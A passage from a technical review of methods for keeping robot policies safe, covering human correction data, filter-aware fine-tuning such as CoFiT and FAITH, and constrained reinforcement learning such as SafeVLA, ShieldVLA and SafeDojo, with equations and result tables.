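| Two rounds of takeovers, timed by AutoIntervene | 80.0 | 123 s |

Corrections worked better than full demonstrations with about a quarter of the recorded time. Most of a full demonstration covers parts of the task that the policy already does well.

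For a filtered robot, this approach would produce data that matches the deployment states better than InteR-VLA's demonstrations do. It would also adapt as those states change, because each round uses the latest policy. However, somebody has to let the robot make mistakes. The 123 seconds include only the time the operator spent steering. An operator also has to stand by during the rest of each rollout, and the team has to retrain the policy and recalibrate the monitor after every round. InteR-VLA requires none of this, because people record all its demonstrations before training and nobody has to run an unfinished policy.

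Tang and Zhi used neither a safety filter nor a VLA, so their method is untested on a filtered VLA. The monitor might also need changes. It compares current images with those in the training data, and a new obstacle would alter the current images even while the arm is still on a familiar path. The monitor might then call the operator before the filter intervenes.

Corrections help VLAs even without a filter. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, fine-tuned π0.5 to control two robotic hands. With 200 demonstrations, the policy succeeded at passing a marker from one hand to the other 10 percent of the time. Adding 50 corrections raised this to 65 percent, and another 50 raised it to 70. On all four tasks that allowed takeovers, policies trained with corrections outperformed those trained on the same number of episodes using only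 demonstrations. However, the extra demonstrations were ordinary ones, so the study did not compare corrections with deliberately varied demonstrations.

The need for operators to step in can also fall quickly. In one *Recova* (2026) task, people took over in seven of eight episodes in the first round of corrections and in none of seven in the fourth.

Training on corrections can damage what a policy could already do, but it can also help the policy recover from failures. In *FailPoint-X* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026), one person took over from a simulated π0.5 2,823 times while it was failing. This took 14 hours of steering and more than 5 hours of marking where each failure began. When restarted from other failures of the same kind, the policy recovered from 51.9 percent of them after training on the successful takeovers, compared with 22.5 percent after equally long training on ordinary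 demonstrations.

From normal starting positions, however, its success fell from 43.9 to 14.0 percent, partly because the policy had copied the operator's slower movements and ran out of time. Mixing ordinary demonstrations into the training data raised success from normal positions to 27.5 percent but lowered recovery to 45.3 percent. A test that always places an obstacle in the way, as InteR-VLA's does, would not reveal this kind of loss.

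A few corrections may also teach the policy very little beyond the scenes they come from. In *OopsieRecover*, Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on five to eight corrections for each simulated kitchen task. The policy improved when it started from the same state as a correction, but not when the objects were elsewhere or the scene was new.

Their alternative leaves the policy unchanged. A vision-language model turns each correction and the operator's spoken or written explanation into a cost, such as a penalty for bringing the mug close to the coffee machine. When the cost becomes relevant, the robot samples several action chunks from the policy, sometimes with a few simple movements added, and executes the one with the lowest predicted cost. On a coffee-mug task, the method reached 84 percent success with 8 corrections, while fine-tuning reached 28 percent with about three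 times as many. But the robot can only choose among these candidates, so the method fails if none of them would correct the problem.

A simulator can also generate the difficult states without an operator. *VLA-Stem* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a small safety policy to recover after steering the arm away from an obstacle. On a real arm with static and moving obstacles, it raised task success from 0–20 percent to 47–60 percent, and it did not lower success when there was no obstacle. Collisions fell from 73–100 percent of trials to 20–40 percent. The safety policy locates obstacles by markers attached to them, which objects in an ordinary home would not have.

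## CoFiT: fine-tuning a pretrained humanoid controller with the filter running

The people who recorded InteR-VLA's demonstrations had to guess where the filter would push the arm. Filter-in-the-loop training avoids that guess by running the filter while the policy trains, so the policy learns from the filter's actual corrections and the states they lead to. In October 2026, Mohnot, Helten and colleagues, from Stanford University and three partner institutions, described a version for humanoid robots, CoFiT (Constrained Filter-aware Tuning), in *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*. CoFiT adapts a pretrained controller to an existing CBF filter.

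These controllers are motion trackers, not VLAs. A tracker receives a reference motion, such as one from a planner or a person steering the robot, and computes joint commands that make the robot follow it without falling. It does not read written instructions or decide what to do next. CoFiT therefore shows how a learned policy can adapt to a filter, but not how well a VLA would.

The team used two trackers. They trained the first from scratch with the recipe of TWIST2, an earlier humanoid system, and gave it feedback about the robot's position in the room. The second was SONIC, a publicly available tracker that takes more resources to pretrain and lacks this feedback.

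The filter works on motor torques. A torque changes the robot's acceleration and only later its speed, so the filter cannot limit dh/dt directly. It defines a second function that combines the distance to the obstacle with the speed of approach,

h₂ = dh/dt + α(h)

and enforces dh₂/dt + α₂(h₂) ≥ 0. Suppose a hand is 0.2 m from an obstacle and approaches it at 0.3 m/s, with α(h) = 2h and α₂(h₂) = 5h₂. Then h₂ is −0.3 + 0.4 = 0.1, and the condition requires the hand to be slowing down by at least 0.1 m/s every second.

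If no torque satisfies all the constraints, the filter relaxes them by an amount called slack, which its quadratic program penalizes. The robot can still enter a forbidden region because of slack, modelling errors and the gaps between control steps. The researchers therefore measure violation time, the percentage of recorded time steps at which some part of the robot is inside a forbidden region.

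### Three mismatches in a blocked reach

Suppose the reference motion has the robot reach forward, but a ball is in the way of its hand. Mohnot and colleagues identify three reasons a tracker trained without the filter handles this badly.

The first is a dynamics mismatch. The tracker learned how the body responds to unaltered commands, but the filter now alters them for many control steps in a row while the robot is balancing. In one simulated run, after the filter had kept the torso away from an obstacle, the robot bent sharply forward and raised a knee, which it did not do with the filter off. Its hand then met another obstacle, so the filter also interfered with the movements that were restoring its balance. Unexpected footsteps can in turn cause errors in the filter, because its model depends on which foot is carrying the robot's weight.

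The tracker's objective also conflicts with the filter's. The tracker earns reward for staying close to the reference, and the reference goes through the ball. As long as the filter holds the hand back, the tracking error remains and the tracker keeps pushing, which caused the violent oscillations mentioned earlier.

Training with the filter on does not necessarily fix this. In the flat-wall example, the filter limited speed to 0.4 m/s at a gap of 0.2 m. A policy that proposes 0.5 m/s and one that proposes 1 m/s would both move at 0.4 m/s, reach the same next state and receive the same reward, so the reward does not favor the milder proposal. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* that this ambiguity also makes it harder to estimate the value of each action, which slows learning.

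They address this by changing the filter to execute a weighted average of the proposed action and a known safe action, with more weight on the safe action as the risk grows. If the safe action is to stand still and has a weight of 0.6, proposals of 0.5 and 1 m/s become 0.2 and 0.4 m/s, so the learner can tell them apart. CoFiT changes the reward instead of the filter.

The third problem is that the filter uses the ball's position, which the tracker's inputs don't include. If the ball is slightly to the left of the hand's path in one scene and slightly to the right in another, the tracker receives identical inputs in both until the filter first acts, so it proposes the same action. But a sideways movement that avoids the ball in one scene would hit it in the other, so a penalty for needing corrections cannot teach the tracker which way to move.

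### What CoFiT adds to the tracker

CoFiT gives the tracker the constraint in terms of its own actions. The filter's constraint has the form Gτ ≤ b, where τ is the vector of joint torques. The joint controllers turn the tracker's action a into a torque τ = Ba + τ₀, where B and τ₀ depend on the current state. Substituting this into the constraint gives

v · a + β ≥ 0, with vᵀ = −GB and β = b − Gτ₀

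This has the same form as the condition w · a + c ≥ 0 for the simple filter at the start. The vector v points towards actions that move the robot away from the obstacle, and β is the margin that would remain if the action were zero. When the ball is on the left, v points towards actions that move the hand to the right, and vice versa.

The filter already computes these quantities for its quadratic program, so they add almost no computation. CoFiT scales v to length 1, divides β by the same factor, and adds h and dh/dt, which indicate how close the obstacle is and how fast it is approaching. For a robot with 29 controlled joints, the description has 32 numbers. The tracker receives this description only for the constraint with the smallest h, but the filter still enforces all the constraints.

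The tracker also receives the previous ten constraint descriptions and the filter's recent corrections, which help it predict how the filter will alter the body's response. CoFiT replaces the original tracker's record of its last proposed action with the action the robot executed. All new connections in the network start with a weight of zero, so the tracker behaves exactly as it did before when fine-tuning begins.

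Finally, CoFiT adds three penalties to the tracker's normal reward:

- **Correction:** exp(−Δτᵀ W Δτ/σ²) − 1, where Δτ is the filter's change to the torques and W weighs its effect on foot contact, motion and posture. The value falls from 0 towards −1 as the correction grows.
- **Unsafe proposal:** the amount by which the proposed torque breaks the most strongly violated constraint.
- **Slack:** the largest relaxation the filter needed.

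The correction penalty resolves the ambiguity in the wall example. With speeds instead of torques, and with W = 1 and σ = 0.5, the penalty is 0.04 for a proposal of 0.5 m/s and 0.76 for a proposal of 1 m/s. The slack penalty covers a case the correction penalty can miss, where a worse proposal makes the filter relax its constraints further but doesn't increase the correction. CoFiT adapts the correction and proposal penalties from *CBF-RL* (2025), a method for training new policies with a filter.

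### Seeing the constraint matters most

The researchers chose this design by comparing 29 configurations of the TWIST2 tracker, with spheres placed close to the reference motion. Giving the tracker only v or only β worked no better than giving it no constraint information, but giving it both greatly reduced violations. The full description also worked better than the obstacle's exact position and shape in room coordinates. This is plausible because a tracker given only the position and shape still has to learn which joint movements would avoid the obstacle.

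In the main simulated tests, the reference motions came from descriptions of household tasks, and the researchers placed spheres, boxes and capsules so that some of them overlapped the reference. They fine-tuned each tracker in five ways, three times each, and then tested every version with the filter on. Tracking error is the average distance between points on the robot's body and the same points in the reference:

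| Fine-tuning | TWIST2: violation time | TWIST2: tracking error | SONIC: violation time | SONIC: tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 23.8% | 4.1 cm | 20.5% | 7.1 cm |
| Filter only | 19.3% | 3.8 cm | 14.2% | 12.6 cm |
| Filter and penalties | 15.5% | 5.5 cm | 13.4% | 13.6 cm |
| Filter and constraint information | 5.0% | 3.5 cm | 12.4% | 12.5 cm |
| CoFiT (all of these) | 1.7% | 4.3 cm | 11.3% | 13.1 cm |

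Fine-tuning TWIST2 with the filter running cut violation time by less than a fifth. Adding the constraint information reduced it to 5 percent and slightly improved tracking, without changing the reward. The penalties helped much less alone than combined with the information, as the example of the two ball positions suggests.

CoFiT also reduced the typical size of the filter's corrections by 78 percent for TWIST2 and 69 percent for SONIC, compared with fine-tuning without the filter.

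SONIC's safety improved less than TWIST2's, and its tracking error almost doubled. Most of that increase was already present after training with the filter alone, so it did not come from CoFiT's additions. Mohnot and colleagues suspect that SONIC drifts because it receives no feedback about its position in the room, but they did not test this. SONIC also had only 2,500 training updates, while TWIST2 had 6,500, which may explain part of the difference in violation time.

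When the reference motion passes through an obstacle, the robot has to deviate from it to avoid a collision. The study measures tracking error but not task success, so it doesn't show whether the robot achieved the purpose of the motion, such as picking something up. Some of the violations that remained after CoFiT were also still deep. For TWIST2, the 95th percentile of the maximum penetration depth was 8.3 cm, down from 15.6 cm without filter training.

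The scenes also required only local adjustments. The researchers did not expect the tracker to find a way around an obstacle that completely blocked its path, as obstacles did in every InteR-VLA test. Recovering from a correction is also easier for a tracker because the reference still specifies where to go, whereas a VLA has to work that out from its camera images.

### Ten reaches towards a basketball

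On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, the team repeated one reaching motion ten times per condition, with a basketball in the hand's path. A motion-capture system measured the positions of the ball and the robot's pelvis. The filter protected a sphere 32 cm across, which included a buffer of about 4 cm around the ball, so a violation could be recorded without the robot touching the ball.

The comparison was between CoFiT and trackers fine-tuned on the same scenes without a filter. The filter was on in all the trials:

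| Tracker and fine-tuning | Violation time | Tracking error | Trials the operator had to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| TWIST2, without the filter | 46.9% | 9.4 cm | 5 of 10 |
| TWIST2, CoFiT | 8.1% | 7.6 cm | 0 of 10 |
| SONIC, without the filter | 7.6% | 5.5 cm | 0 of 10 |
| SONIC, CoFiT | 5.2% | 12.2 cm | 0 of 10 |

Operators stopped the TWIST2 trials because the robot was thrashing. If CoFiT made no difference, a split as uneven as five stops to none would occur about 3 percent of the time. For SONIC, the drop in violation time could easily be due to chance, but the rise in tracking error is clear. A developer whose tracker already works well with the filter may therefore gain little from CoFiT and lose tracking accuracy.

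The real-robot trials did not include a tracker trained with the filter but without the constraint information, so the evidence that this information matters more than training with the filter comes only from simulation.

### Reinforcement learning through a filter

Other researchers train policies through a filter without using safety penalties. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) treats the filter as part of the robot's environment. The policy proposes an action, the filter changes it if necessary, and the policy learns from the task reward that follows.

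The justification for fine-tuning with the filter running is a theorem about a perfect filter, one that always keeps the robot safe and never changes a safe action. Such a filter allows every safe way of doing the task and blocks every unsafe one, so the best policy with the filter on earns as much reward as the best safe policy without one. If a filter lowers performance, either the filter is imperfect or the policy has not adapted to it.

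FAITH has to learn its filter, so the theorem does not cover the deployed system. One network learns a function Q(s, a), which estimates the worst harm that will follow action a even if the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards. Another network learns to turn the proposed action a into an executed action a′ that minimises

‖a′ − a‖² + λ · max(0, Q(s, a′) + δ)

Here δ is a safety margin and λ is a large number. If a safe action exists, the filter picks one close to the proposal. If none exists, the second term steers the filter toward the least harmful action, whereas an ordinary quadratic program would have no solution.

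Zhang and colleagues tested FAITH on a simulated G1 that had to keep out of an area representing a person. While walking, the robot stayed out in 99.95 percent of 4,096 runs, compared with 80.4 percent without a filter, and kept 97 percent of the unfiltered reward. However, adding a simple CBF filter to a walking policy trained without it worked almost as well, keeping the robot out in 99.7 percent of runs with the same reward. Walking around a forbidden area may require little adaptation to the filter.

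In a harder task, each run began with a push to the robot. FAITH kept the robot out of the area in 85.5 percent of runs. This was less than one percentage point better than the most cautious CBF filter, and FAITH earned about 30 percent less reward. It often let the robot fall away from the person, because a fall did not count as unsafe.

Two simpler simulations isolate the effect of training through the filter. In one, a car had to drive in circles within limits. Training its policy without the filter's corrections reduced the reward from 19.2 to 9.0 and the share of safe runs from 100 to 98.4 percent. In the other, a point mass had to brake in time, and the reward fell much less.

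In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained four-legged robots for a game in which each player tries to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Their method, S2C, first trains a filter against an opponent that tries to make the robot fail, then trains the playing policy with that filter running.

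They describe the resulting policies as "minimally exploitable", meaning that an opponent can gain little by looking for their weaknesses. In the symmetric game, the strongest opponent in the tests had a win rate against S2C only 11 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Against the other policies, this margin was 54 to 75 points.

The study also measured what happens when a policy meets the filter only after training. These are average win rates in percent against all the methods in the tournament. In the asymmetric game, one robot attacks and the other defends:

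| How training handled safety | Symmetric game, without → with filter | Asymmetric game, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0 → 51.3 | 68.1 → 46.0 |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8 → 53.5 | 51.4 → 41.6 |
| Adaptive penalty | 37.2 → 44.6 | 63.0 → 49.5 |
| Limit on expected violations | 37.6 → 40.5 | 22.3 → 30.6 |
| Filter running (S2C) | 76.5 with filter | 77.5 with filter |

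In the asymmetric game, three of the four policies had win rates 10 to 22 percentage points lower with the filter, even though none of them became noticeably less safe. A violation loses the game, so a filter that prevents violations should raise the win rate if it does no other harm. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies keep proposing unsafe actions in some states, so the filter keeps interrupting them. Researchers see the same interference in filtered VLAs, but these policies were trained by trial and error instead of imitation.

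FAITH and S2C succeeded without telling the policy what the filter was doing, while the TWIST2 tracker improved little from training with the filter alone. A likely reason is that the FAITH and S2C policies already had inputs showing where the danger was. The FAITH humanoid received distances to the forbidden area in 64 directions, and the S2C robots received the positions of both players. The TWIST2 tracker had no such input until CoFiT added one. Its reference also led straight into the obstacle, so its reward conflicted with the filter more directly.

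### Imitating the filter's corrections

A developer training a policy from demonstrations could use the filter to correct the training data instead of running it alongside the policy. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) alternates between two kinds of training step. An imitation step moves the network's actions towards the demonstrator's, then several safety steps move them towards the nearest actions a filter would accept. The finished policy runs without a filter.

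They prove that, under certain conditions, the network's actions become safe at every state in the training data. The proof covers no other states. In regions the demonstrations do not contain, the method has not corrected the policy's proposals, so their safety depends on how the network generalises.

In experiments with a simulated racing car, the demonstrator was an automatic controller that sometimes left the track. A policy trained by plain imitation of this controller failed in 55 of 360 runs. With a filter, the controller never left the track, but a policy trained to imitate it still did in 24 of 360 runs. The interleaved method failed in 7 of 720 runs, with slightly faster laps than either imitation policy.

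The researchers trained these policies with DAgger, so the learning policy's own driving influenced which states entered the data. To find out where the improvement came from, they trained new policies by plain imitation on data gathered during runs of the interleaved method. These policies failed in 13 of 360 runs, compared with 110 for policies trained the same way on data from ordinary runs.

The safety steps therefore helped mainly by changing where the car went while it collected data, so a team with only a fixed set of demonstrations is unlikely to get the same benefit.

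The filter changed the action at only 6 to 7.5 percent of the states used in the safety steps, which also weakened the direct effect of the corrections. Because one network produces the actions for all states, 88 to 95 percent of the squared change in actions from those steps fell on states that needed no correction. A VLA's demonstrations may well have the same problem, since most of them take place far from any obstacle.

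### VLAs trained with a safeguard, but not on filtered rollouts

Researchers have begun to include safeguards in VLA training. *ActSafeGuard* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes π0.5 with limits on the positions and speeds in each action chunk, and applies its safeguard at every flow-matching step. If an unfinished action is at 0.3, the limit is 0.5 and the model's next step would add 0.4, the safeguard halves the step so that the action ends at the limit.

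Training accounts for this shortening. Once a step reaches a limit, making it longer in the same direction has no effect, so the model learns only from changes that turn the step along the limit. An ordinary cut-off would lose this learning signal. Every executed step respected the limits. With position limits, success averaged 80.3 percent over four tasks, compared with 75.3 percent for the unrestricted π0.5. A simpler method that truncated unsafe steps reached 77.3 percent, so learning with the safeguard brought at most a small gain.

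Limits on positions and speeds do not prevent collisions with objects. *Learning Safe Flow-Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, extends the idea to obstacles. The safeguard uses a collision checker to test whether an arm position is allowed, and shortens flow-matching steps so that they stop before reaching a forbidden position. During training, it also tests points on both sides of the boundary between allowed and forbidden positions to estimate which way the boundary faces.

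The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on 150 demonstrations in which a simulated arm moved a bottle past another bottle. These are the results over 30 episodes per method:

| Policy | Task completed | Safe time steps | Time to generate a chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 without the safeguard | 13 | 78.3% | 0.07 s |
| Safeguard, no learning from the boundary | 8 | 100% | 1.8 s |
| Safeguard, learning from the boundary | 11 | 100% | 1.3 s |

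The safeguard clearly prevented unsafe steps, but the differences in success are small enough to be due to chance. The experiment didn't test a normally trained π0.5 with the safeguard added only at deployment, which would have been the most useful comparison, so it is unclear how much of the result depends on training with the safeguard. The collision checker relied on exact information from the simulator, and generating a chunk took about 19 times as long with the safeguard.

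More importantly, neither method lets the robot move during training. The model learns to produce safeguarded actions for the observations in the demonstrations. This brings the actions in training closer to those in deployment, but the states still come from the demonstrations, so the model gets no practice in the unfamiliar positions where policies got lost in the AEGIS and PACS experiments.

No published study seems to have trained a VLA on its own rollouts with a collision filter running. One obstacle is the amount of computation required. Wu and colleagues trained small networks in 8,192 simulated games at once. If π0.5 needs 0.07 seconds per chunk and predicts four chunks per second of motion, one second of practice in that many simulations would take about 38 minutes to compute one chunk at a time. Batching and more processors would shorten this a great deal. *ShieldVLA* (2026) shows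 that VLAs can be trained with reinforcement learning, though it does so without a runtime filter.

A simulator also has to produce the policy's observations. For the FAITH humanoid, these were joint measurements and 64 distances, which are fairly easy to simulate. A VLA needs realistic camera images, including the unusual views that follow a correction. Training on a real robot avoids this problem, and the filter would prevent many collisions, but someone would have to reset the scene after every attempt. Trackers also receive a reward at each moment for staying close to the reference, whereas a VLA may be rewarded only at the end, if it has put the sponge in the basket.

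Finally, the policy may come to depend on the filter it trained with. In the CBF-RL experiments, policies that trained with a filter but without penalties did well with the filter on and much worse without it, while policies that also received penalties still reached their goals without it. The CoFiT and S2C studies did not test a trained policy with a different filter. Zhang and colleagues replaced FAITH's filter network with a search over sampled actions, guided by the same function Q. The point mass did about as well as before, but the car's share of safe runs fell from 100 to 96.9 percent. Q and the safety margin stayed the same in that test, so it is still unknown whether a new margin or a different α would require retraining. For this reason, Huang and colleagues present it as an advantage that InteR-VLA uses no rollouts or filter-specific tuning.

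CoFiT's constraint information may be easier to transfer to a VLA than its training method. Any CBF filter on a robot arm already computes the w and c in w · a + c ≥ 0, and these mean the same thing whatever the obstacle's shape. A team could record them while people steer a filtered robot past obstacles, then fine-tune a VLA with them as an extra input. This would require no reinforcement learning, but it is untested. If the filter rarely acted during the demonstrations, the VLA might learn to ignore the extra input.

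## SafeVLA and ShieldVLA: fine-tuning under safety constraints

Safety-constrained fine-tuning aims to produce a safer policy, which should need less intervention from a runtime filter. The VLA practises tasks in simulation and earns reward for completing them, while training limits its expected unsafe behaviour. Unlike in filter-in-the-loop training, nothing overrides its actions during practice.

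This training makes VLAs much safer in simulation. The studies below did not test whether a runtime filter would then rarely need to intervene.

### Putting a price on unsafe behaviour

The mathematical framework is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of states, actions, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, a reward r for progress on the task and a cost c for unsafe behaviour. The policy should solve

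maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ b

E is the average over many episodes, b is the cost limit, and γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards and costs count slightly less.

The Lagrangian method replaces the limit with a price λ, called a multiplier. The policy maximises its expected reward minus λ times its expected cost, and training adjusts the price after each batch of episodes:

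λ ← max{0, λ + η(C − b)}

Here C is the average cost in the batch and η is the step size. The penalty weight rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once it is below.

Suppose a robot can take a short route, which succeeds 90 percent of the time with 11 violations per episode, or a detour, which succeeds 80 percent of the time with 1 violation. The limit is 3 violations per episode. If a success adds 1 to the score and each violation subtracts λ, the short route scores 0.9 − 11λ and the detour scores 0.8 − λ, so the detour is better once λ exceeds 0.01.

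Let λ start at 0.001 and η be 0.001. The robot takes the short route and exceeds the limit by 8, so λ rises to 0.009 and, after another batch, to 0.017. The robot then takes the detour, which is 2 below the limit, so λ falls by 0.002 per batch. After four batches λ is back at 0.009, the robot returns to the short route, and the cycle repeats. The robot takes the short route in one batch out of five, so its average cost is (11 + 4 × 1)/5 = 3.

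That meets the limit exactly, although a fifth of the episodes still have 11 violations. A real policy changes its probabilities gradually instead of switching but can end up with the same mixture. A limit on expected cost restricts the average over episodes, while a CBF condition applies at every moment.

### How SafeVLA defines and provokes unsafe behaviour

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) applied this framework to a mobile robot with one arm. The paper describes this as the first systematic attempt to build safety constraints into VLAs this way. In simulated homes, the robot is asked to find an object, pick one up, or fetch one, which combines the first two tasks. It chooses from 20 actions, such as moving 20 cm or turning 30 degrees, and has up to 600 steps.

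The cost counts five kinds of unsafe event:

- **Corners:** the robot collides in a confined space.
- **Blind spots:** it hits something that it saw earlier but that is no longer in view.
- **Fragile collections:** it disturbs objects in a tightly packed group.
- **Critical points:** it makes a precariously placed object fall or shift, perhaps by bumping the table under it. The simulator finds such objects by giving each one a tiny push and checking whether it moves.
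- **Dangerous equipment:** it touches something on a list of hazards, such as a lit stove.

Each event adds 1 to the cost. A collision that fits none of these descriptions adds nothing, but such gaps seem small. When the team later checked five other kinds of event, including hitting walls and doors, the original definitions already covered more than 95 percent of each kind.

A policy can only learn to avoid hazards that it meets during training. The team therefore trained in 150,000 generated homes with narrow corners, crowded shelves and unstable objects. Training in single rooms without these features raised the safety cost on the object-finding task from 1.9 to 5.0 per episode and lowered the success rate from 86.5 to 64.5 percent.

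Training started from SPOC, a policy that had learned by imitating demonstrations in simulation. For each action the robot tried, the program estimated how much more reward than usual followed (A_r) and how much more cost (A_c). It then made the action more or less likely according to

(A_r − λA_c) / (1 + λ)

If A_r is 0.5 and A_c is 0.2, the result is 0.15 for λ = 1, which makes the action more likely, and −0.06 for λ = 4, which makes it less likely.

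The team set the cost limit at 20 percent of the cost reached by a policy trained only for task success. For finding an object, the limit was 2.3 per episode.

### What SafeVLA achieved

The main comparison is with FLaRe, which fine-tunes the same starting policy for task success alone. Another version of FLaRe subtracts a fixed penalty for each violation. Each cell gives the success rate and the average cost per episode, over about 200 test episodes per task in homes that the policies had not seen:

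| Task | Starting policy | FLaRe | FLaRe with fixed penalty | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 43.0% / 13.5 | 82.2% / 12.4 | 75.0% / 4.8 | 86.5% / 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 86.0% / 10.3 | 91.2% / 7.1 | 91.8% / 7.5 | 92.8% / 0.4 |
| Fetch an object | 14.0% / 14.0 | 60.5% / 43.4 | 45.0% / 18.2 | 63.7% / 8.1 |

FLaRe, which trains for success alone, made the robot much better at fetching but tripled its safety cost, the measure of violations. SafeVLA kept the improvement with less than a fifth of FLaRe's safety cost. The published 83.58 percent reduction compares average safety costs over the three tasks, so it mostly reflects fetching, which accounts for 69 percent of FLaRe's total. The published 3.85 percent gain in success is relative and equals about 3 percentage points, which could be chance.

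SafeVLA also stayed fairly safe when it could not succeed. In scenes with unfamiliar goals and instructions, where every policy failed almost every time, SafeVLA averaged 2.2 violations per episode, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe. According to Zhang and colleagues, SafeVLA usually explored cautiously for a while and then largely stopped moving.

The total cost doesn't show how particular risks change. In a breakdown by type of event, violations in corners fell from 7.8 per episode with FLaRe to 0.5 with SafeVLA, but contacts with dangerous equipment rose from 0.020 to 0.065. Those contacts are so rare that a single episode could explain the increase. Still, the training objective gives touching a stove the same weight as bumping into a wall, so one more stove contact and one fewer wall collision would leave the total cost unchanged. The SafeVLA paper names severity weights as future work.

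A low average cost also does not mean that most successes are safe. *SafeVLA* does not report the safe success rate, but a later study, *ShieldVLA*, measured it at 59 percent for finding an object and 34 percent for fetching, with average costs almost the same as those in *SafeVLA*. Compared with the success rates in the table, these rates suggest that about a third of SafeVLA's successful searches and almost half of its successful fetches included a violation.

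All these results come from simulation. The team also ran a policy on a real two-armed robot, where it avoided obstacles while picking up objects, but published no success or violation rates for it.

### ShieldVLA: reward in safe states, recovery in unsafe ones

ShieldVLA (September 2026) addresses a weakness in SafeVLA's use of a single multiplier, λ, for all states. If one dangerous corner raises λ to 4, SafeVLA divides the reward signal by 5 everywhere, including in the middle of an empty room. ShieldVLA instead decides for each state whether the policy should learn to make progress or to get out of danger.

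The decision relies on a learned safety value, similar to the one in the filter for the Skittles task. Let ℓ(o) be a safety score for the current observation o, positive if it is safe and negative if it is not. A network learns a function Q that satisfies

Q(o, a) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(o) + γ · min{ℓ(o), max Q(o′, a′)}

where o′ is the next observation and the maximum is over the next action a′. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the current score is a comfortable 0.5, but the best value available after action a is −0.4. Then Q is 0.005 − 0.396 = −0.391. The action is unsafe because of where it leads, even though nothing has gone wrong yet.

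If Q for the policy's usual action is above a small threshold, the state counts as safe and the training update uses only the task reward. Otherwise, the update leaves out the reward and shifts the action in the direction that raises Q fastest. A multiplier still controls the strength of these recovery updates, but it has no effect in safe states.

In the experiments with continuous actions, the researchers used the action that the current policy would take instead of maximizing over actions. A negative Q then means that this policy is heading for a violation, though a better policy might still avoid it.

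The safety score comes from a vision-language model, so nobody has to label individual images. For the wheeled robot, the model rates each camera image on five questions, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room there is to get around it. The program adds up the ratings with fixed weights and uses a formula to convert the sum into ℓ. The formula is fitted to one label per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened.

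These scores are weak evidence about a single image. In a test on images taken before contact, the model rated an unsafe image as riskier than a safe one about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, even after the researchers added two questions.

The scores still helped in some tests. Replacing them with a binary collision signal lowered the safe success rate from 54 to 31 percent for the wheeled robot and from 45 to 25 percent for an arm. For fetching, however, the replacement raised it from 49 to 60 percent.

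### What the 57 percent and the 0.13 average over

The researchers compared ShieldVLA with SafeVLA's method in five simulated environments, with 200 test episodes in each. An episode counted as a success only if the robot reached its goal without a single violation, so the success rates are safe success rates. The three numbers in each cell are for fine-tuning without safety, SafeVLA and ShieldVLA:

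| Environment | Safe success (%) | Average cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Car steering round obstacles | 8 / 22 / 32 | 45.7 / 2.7 / 1.3 |
| Wheeled robot driving to a ball | 30 / 34 / 54 | 22.2 / 14.6 / 6.9 |
| Mobile robot finding an object | 45 / 59 / 68 | 13.2 / 1.8 / 1.4 |
| Mobile robot fetching an object | 15 / 34 / 49 | 14.1 / 9.0 / 5.5 |
| Arm reaching past a cylinder | 10 / 34 / 45 | 45.0 / 13.4 / 3.5 |

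The published gain of 0.13, or 13 percentage points, is the average of the five differences in safe success. These differences range from 9 points for finding an object, which could be chance, to 20 points for the wheeled robot.

The published 57 percent cut in cumulative safety cost is less certain. The reductions in the paper's table range from 21 percent for finding an object to 74 percent for the arm, and average 47 percent. The average would be 57 percent only if ShieldVLA's cost for the car were zero, as in one sentence of the paper, rather than 1.3, as in the table.

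The car also has a small image-based controller, not a full VLA. The arm has a full VLA, but it only reaches for a target without grasping. Even on this reaching task, more than half of the episodes under ShieldVLA failed or included a violation.

One test isolated the effect of switching between reward and recovery when training the wheeled robot. SafeVLA's method achieved 34 percent safe success with a cost of 14.6. Using the same Q as a penalty in every state gave 33 percent and a cost of 7.8, while using the switch gave 54 percent and 6.9. Most of the reduction in cost therefore came from the learned safety value, and nearly all the gain in success came from the switch.

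### SafeDojo: practising inside a predicted video

Both methods need a simulator that shows what happens when the robot hits something. *SafeDojo* (2026) replaces the simulator during practice with a world model that predicts the video an action chunk would produce. One network estimates from the predicted frames whether the task is succeeding, and another estimates the probability of contact at each step. SafeDojo compares 16 imagined attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones, using a Lagrange multiplier to weigh success against contact.

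The policy in these tests was OpenVLA-OFT, an open VLA that the researchers had first fine-tuned on collision-free demonstrations. They trained on Level I of SafeLIBERO and also ran AEGIS on the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. The table gives averages over the 16 Level I tasks, in percent of episodes:

| Method | No collision | Task completed | Safe success | Failed without a collision |
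|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 63.9 | 52.1 | 39.0 | 24.9 |
| Starting policy with AEGIS | 81.5 | 32.4 | 28.5 | 53.0 |
| SafeVLA's method | 71.3 | 54.3 | 45.0 | 26.3 |
| SafeDojo | 72.8 | 64.5 | 53.3 | 19.5 |

The filter prevented the most collisions but had the lowest safe success rate, because it more than doubled the share of episodes that failed without a collision. SafeDojo raised both safety and success. On Level II, where the obstacles were in positions it had not trained on, it had nearly the same safe success rate as SafeVLA's method (49.6 and 49.5 percent).

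On real arms, SafeDojo completed 35 of 50 runs safely, compared with 18 for SafeVLA's method and 8 for AEGIS. Each of the five tasks had only ten runs per method.

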